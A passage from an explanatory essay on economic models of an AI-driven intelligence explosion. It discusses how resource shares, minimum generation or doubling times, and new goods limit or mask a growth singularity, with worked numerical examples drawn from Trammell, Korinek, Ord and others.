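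*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that productivity gains from automated AI research are not yet large enough to cause an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. This conclusion is about the software loop and depends on the same uncertain estimates of returns to research.

### What calm statistics can and cannot rule out

Nordhaus's tests and the laboratory data are compatible because they concern different parts of the economy. The tests measure whether machines are replacing labor in production, and a loop that starts in research could run for some time before it affected production.

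One reason is that AI research is a very small part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti's figure for infinitely productive software suggests that an explosion confined to software could run its full course and raise GDP by about as much as an ordinary year of growth.

Another is timing. In the earlier example where software research has an r of 1.2, the singularity comes six years after AI takes over the research. Efficiency grows by 100 percent a year at the start, 200 percent after three years and 600 percent after five, so most of the acceleration comes in the final year. Official statistics on output and income arrive months late, and economists usually want several years of data before they call something a trend. Trammell and Korinek also argue that conventional indicators would give very little warning of a singularity that begins in research, so steady growth in those indicators cannot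 rule one out.

Calm data is still evidence against a singularity, but its strength depends on where the explosion would start. Suppose statistics would look normal today with a probability of 99 percent if no explosion were coming, and 95 percent if one were about to start in research. Seeing normal statistics should then make someone very slightly less confident that an explosion is coming. If the explosion were instead about to come from automated production, the probability of normal statistics might be only 30 percent, and the same observation would be much stronger evidence against it. These probabilities are invented to illustrate a real contrast. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that machines are not about to drive an explosion through production alone, but almost no evidence about what is happening inside laboratories.

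Better evidence would have to come from AI research itself. To estimate its returns, economists would need to know how laboratories divide their spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes that governments require companies to report such figures, because outsiders might otherwise not notice substantial automation. Companies currently decide what outsiders can see. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors develop AI faster.

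## Why infinite output is read as a failure of the model

Hardly anyone who works with these models expects output to become infinite. In an earlier version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek write that basic physics seems to rule out both infinite output and endless exponential growth. They are interested in paths that resemble the singular one for a while, until an input that has rarely limited growth, such as land or energy, starts to limit it.

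Ord compares this to physics, where a singularity often marks where a model breaks down and something it leaves out takes over. If all of the Earth's mass sat at a single point, Newton's law would give a rock falling from rest at the Moon's distance infinite speed after 4.9 days. The real rock hits the ground about six minutes before that, at 11 kilometers per second (ignoring the air). The point-mass model gets almost the whole fall right, but the top speed depends on the Earth's radius, which the model leaves out.

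A shortage of resources, a minimum time for making improvements, or a maximum level of technology could keep output from becoming infinite. Nobody knows how far away these limits are.

### Land, energy and minerals

Once AI workers can replace people, investment can increase every rival input in the basic equations. But land and minerals are rival inputs too, and investment can't make more of them. If a fraction w of income goes to the owners of natural resources, and machines do all the other work, then α is 1−w instead of 1, and the feedback strength is

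γ = ξ/(wβ)

Trammell and Korinek put the resource share below 5 percent and see no clear upward trend in it. If the resource share w is 0.05, machines do all research, λ is 1 and β is 3.1, then γ is about 6.5. Doubling w to 0.10 halves γ to about 3.2, still far above 1.

The thresholds for automation also change little. If machines do the same share of tasks in goods production and research, the share needed for a singularity rises from 76 percent to 79 percent when the resource share is 5 percent, and to 82 percent when it is 10 percent. Davidson and colleagues' model, which includes software and chips, also has a variant with a 10 percent resource share. If those 10 points are taken from labor's share, the threshold for equal automation everywhere rises from 13.3 to 13.6 percent.

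Resources delay the singularity somewhat. If machines do everything else, an economy on its final path that grows by 20 percent a year is about 26 years from the singularity if resources have no share, 29 years if they have a 5 percent share and 35 years if they have a 10 percent share.

The effect is larger if technology improves at a fixed rate. Full automation of goods production would then lead to double-exponential growth, but even a small resource share reduces this to ordinary exponential growth, at the rate of technological progress divided by the resource share. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and the resource share is 5 percent, output grows by 20 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek call the loss of double-exponential growth a technicality when the resource share is this small.

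All these figures assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between resources and everything else, so the resource share stays the same however many machines there are. If the elasticity is below 1, the share rises as machines multiply. In the long run, output can then grow only as fast as people or AI find ways to get more out of each unit of resources.

Resources can limit growth even if the resource share is low today. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, the resource share starts at 5 percent, and nobody finds any resource-saving ideas. Output can never exceed 20 times its initial level. Well before output reaches that limit, the feedback becomes too weak to sustain accelerating growth. This happens when the resource share reaches r, or 32 percent, by which time the effective stock of machines has grown about ninefold and output a little over sixfold.

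Trammell and Korinek point out that the measured elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is well below 1 over short periods but rises over longer ones. They think this suggests the resource share has stayed low only because resource-saving technology has kept improving. They still expect a substantial period of acceleration if both sectors become fully automated soon, because growth won't start to slow until the resource share has risen a lot.

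Physical limits also leave a lot of room for growth. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronics occur in low concentrations throughout the crust, so people could extract more of them with enough energy. If energy use rose in step with output, it could double about 12 times before it matched the rate of incoming sunlight. This would take 43 years at 20 percent growth, but about a year at one doubling a month.

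### The time each improvement takes

The equations treat the feedback loop as continuous, but it actually proceeds in steps. Ord compares it to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the microphone and speaker are 30 meters apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a continuous equation to work well. The steps in AI development are much longer, because a new model or generation of chips takes months or years.

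Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and proves that a singularity requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the gains in A to add up to infinity. If the trips take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, the sum is infinite, and there is no singularity however much A gains each time. But if the first trip takes 1 year and each later trip takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many trips fit into 10 years. Even a fixed addition to A on each trip then produces a singularity after 10 years.

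Suppose that no trip can take less than a month. In the example where each trip is 10 percent shorter, the loop reaches this limit after 24 trips, a little over nine years from the start. If each trip raises A by 20 percent, A has grown about 80-fold by then. After that, it grows exponentially, by a factor of nine a year, and never becomes infinite.

Some loops are far shorter than a month. In Ord's examples, a loop takes decades if it requires a successor to today's most advanced machines for printing chips, months if it requires better training methods, and seconds if an AI system rewrites the software around it. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly if everything else stays the same.

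### The ten-year example with a speed limit

The equation dA/dt = cA^1.5 with initial growth of 20 percent a year, used earlier to illustrate hyperbolic growth, reaches infinity after 10 years. Each doubling takes 29 percent of the time that is left. Suppose A can't double in less than a month, because building chips, training models and running experiments takes at least that long and each round at best doubles A. Under the equation, A would have to double in less than a month once fewer than 0.28 years are left, so the equation stops applying after about 9.7 years. By then A has risen about 1,200-fold. If A then doubles every month, it reaches about 13,000 times its initial level 10 years after the start and keeps growing.

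The table compares this limit with a longer and a shorter one.

| Shortest possible doubling time | Equation fails after | A at that point | A in year 10 | Growth rate from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 8.6 | 91 | 69% |
| 1 month | 9.7 years | 1,200 | 13,000 | 830% |
| 1 day | 9.99 years | 1.1 million | 12 million | 25,000% |

Cutting the limit on doubling time from a year to a month postpones the equation's failure by only three years, but lets A rise 144 times as high first. With a one-year limit, the equation is wrong for the last third of the decade, but A still ends the decade at 91 times its initial level, compared with 7.4 times under constant 20 percent growth. Nothing special happens in year 10 in any of the three cases. If the shortest possible doubling time were more than 2.9 years, the equation would fail at once, because its first doubling takes that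 long.

A limit on doubling time is stricter than a limit on generation time, and Ord warns against confusing them. Suppose improvements in this example arrive exactly once a year, and each year's gain depends on A at the start of that year. Then A is 23 times its initial level after 10 years, 12,600 times after 15 years and about 10^22 times after 20. It is always finite, but by the sixteenth year a single round of improvement multiplies it by 23. A fixed generation time therefore rules out infinity but not absurdly fast growth. Limiting doubling time as well requires assuming a limit on how much a single round can multiply A.

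Ord finds it plausible that each trip around the loop would improve A by a roughly constant proportion. Growth would then go through four phases. It would start at the pace of human research, speed up as automation shortens the loop, settle at a much faster exponential rate when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally slow as A approaches some ceiling. A singular model could describe only the second phase well.

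Delays matter much less when growth is moderately fast. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investing in AI workers and being able to use them only slightly lower the growth rate in their model without technological progress, where growth can reach 30 percent a year.

### Infinite quantities without explosive GDP

Not every infinity is impossible. Engineers may measure a machine's reliability by the average number of attempts between failures, which is 100 for a machine that succeeds 99 percent of the time, 1,000 at 99.9 percent and infinite at 100 percent. Ord uses a measure of this kind to show that a singularity could happen, because a machine that never fails is not a paradox. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, also contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, but physicists later found that it resulted only from the coordinates.

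The choice of measure also affects what infinite output would mean. The growth models in this literature usually have one good, so output is its quantity. An actual economy has many goods, and its real GDP growth is the average growth of their quantities, weighted by spending on each. If a good accounts for 20 percent of spending and its quantity rises by 1 percent, it adds 0.2 percent to GDP. When a good becomes abundant, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it, so its growth gets less weight.

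*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) gives an example with two goods. Automation makes production of an existing good grow faster and also makes a new good possible. After 14 years of rapid growth, people spend only one sixty-seventh of their money on the old good. Its quantity then grows by 100 percent a year while the quantity of the new good stays the same, so GDP grows by only 1.5 percent a year. If nobody had invented the new good, GDP would grow by 100 percent a year, and everyone would be worse off.

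In that example people always spend the same share on the old good, so if its quantity became infinite, GDP would too. This is no longer true if people can have enough of it. Suppose the quantity of a good follows the ten-year example, and its share of spending is inversely proportional to its quantity. By year nine the quantity has risen 100-fold and its growth rate tenfold, but its share has fallen to a hundredth of its initial level. The good therefore adds a tenth as much to GDP growth as it did at the start, and its contribution falls to zero as the quantity goes to infinity.

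*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) extends this to an endless line of goods, each of which becomes free and unlimited in turn. Six months before a good becomes free, its quantity is growing by about 290 percent a year. A day before, its quantity is growing 21 times as fast, at about 6,200 percent a year, but the good's share of spending has fallen to a twenty-first of what it was. The faster growth and the smaller share cancel exactly for every good at every moment, so GDP grows at a constant 400 percent a year. The rate is 400 percent because the line of goods is measured in years. If the process ran 200 times slower, GDP would grow at 2 percent a year, and every good would still have its own singularity.

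Trammell suggests books as an analogy. Anyone with an internet connection can already open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but people spend their money on new books. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2023) also explains steady GDP growth by a constant flow of new goods, without exponential growth in their quantity, quality or variety.

Jess Riedel, replying to Trammell, argued that this is essentially Baumol's cost disease, and that the result comes from the assumed preferences and not from automation or new goods. Trammell agrees that the two are closely related. But the usual Baumol argument concerns existing goods that are hard to produce faster, whereas new goods could hold back GDP growth even after machines do all the work. Riedel also expects GDP to grow fast if enough people want things with no upper limit, such as computers the size of planets. They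 therefore disagree mostly about what people will want when they are thousands of times richer, and there is no evidence on that. Trammell doesn't consider the new-goods argument a very strong reason to expect slow GDP growth.

Technology could advance explosively while GDP growth stays ordinary, so the infinity in the models need not appear in measured GDP. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) proposes a different way to track living standards, based on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. It estimates that lifetime well-being in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas conventional methods suggest it roughly doubled. However, if the correct interest rate were 4 percentage points higher than the one the paper uses, the same method would show a fall of more than half.

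### Does the infinity discredit the model?

Some readers take infinite output as proof that the functional forms are wrong outside the range of the data, and conclude that the model's predictions for the years before the singularity are no more trustworthy than the singularity itself. Erdil and Besiroglu take explosive growth seriously, but they concede that predicting it means extending growth models beyond the range where anyone has tested them.

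Infinite output is by itself weak evidence that the model fails, because exponential growth also becomes impossible eventually. If energy use grew with output at 2 percent a year, it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface in about 430 years. Few people would distrust a 2 percent growth forecast for the next decade because of that limit.

Ord observes that a hyperbola probably stops fitting earlier than an exponential does, but not necessarily at a lower level. If technology could improve at most a millionfold, both models would describe the whole improvement. Exponential growth of 20 percent a year would reach the limit after 69 years, and the hyperbola in the ten-year example would reach it in its last four days.

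A critic therefore has to show that some limit takes effect early, and roughly how early. The objection would be serious if the shortest possible doubling time were a year, or if output could rise only sixfold before resources ran short. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who appeal to physical limits rarely work out how much growth those limits would allow.

They ask the same question about regulation, which could stop an acceleration long before physical limits do. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the gains from AI would give governments and companies strong reasons to evade or repeal the rules. The closest precedent they cite is England, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines, workers and blueprints from the 1780s until England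 dropped the bans in the 1840s. But England was trying to stop a technology from spreading to other countries, so its failure is weak evidence about whether governments could agree to slow one down at home.

Defenders of the models think the useful result is the threshold rather than the infinity, and that above the threshold the equations may describe a long acceleration even though they eventually fail. Ord counts a model as successful if it fits a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives, such as an exponential.

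To meet that standard, a defender has to show that the feedback stays strong as technology improves, and a γ above 1 at today's values isn't enough for that. Ord illustrates the difficulty by subtracting a term from the growth equation that is tiny at first and eventually stops growth altogether. For instance, the ten-year example could become

dA/dt = cA^1.5 (1 − A/1000)

Growth now stops when A reaches 1,000 times its initial level. But when A has quadrupled, around year five, it is growing at 39.8 percent a year instead of 40 percent, and no economic statistic is precise enough to reveal the difference. The 1960 population formula had the same weakness, since its good fit to past data could not show that families would become smaller.

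Ord suggests measuring how long each cycle of the loop takes at AI laboratories, and says governments might require companies to report it, especially for the main stages of training. A long acceleration would be more plausible if that time kept falling as AI took over more of the work. If it stopped falling at, say, six months, the equations would already be close to failing.

### Why the threshold gives neither a date nor a peak

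In the single equation, a singularity occurs whenever ε is positive, but its date depends on the size of ε. With initial growth of 20 percent, lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.05 moves the singularity from 10 years away to 100.

The peak growth rate depends on the limits that the equation leaves out. The three rows of the table above use the same equation and singularity date, but growth peaks at 69, 830 or 25,000 percent a year. Which limit comes first also depends on ε. If ε is 0.05 and A can't double in less than a year, growth doesn't reach this speed limit until year 71, by which time A would have risen more than 40-billion-fold. A ceiling on technology or a shortage of resources would probably have ended the acceleration long before then.

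Progress can be very fast without crossing the threshold. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. The growth curve would keep its shape, but many of the dangers of an explosion would still arise.

Trammell has tried to estimate the peak growth rate. If machines can build more machines, output can't grow faster than their reproduction rate multiplied by the share of output invested. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and robots might eventually do better. Trammell's central case for a fully automated economy is therefore a peak growth rate roughly one to ten million times today's, but the middle half of the estimated range runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times.

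Trammell also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds GDP back before its growth has risen more than tenfold. It could be natural resources or something people want for its own sake, such as unspoiled beaches, historical artifacts or contact with other people. Taking both possibilities together, Trammell gives even odds that GDP growth never exceeds about ten times its current rate.
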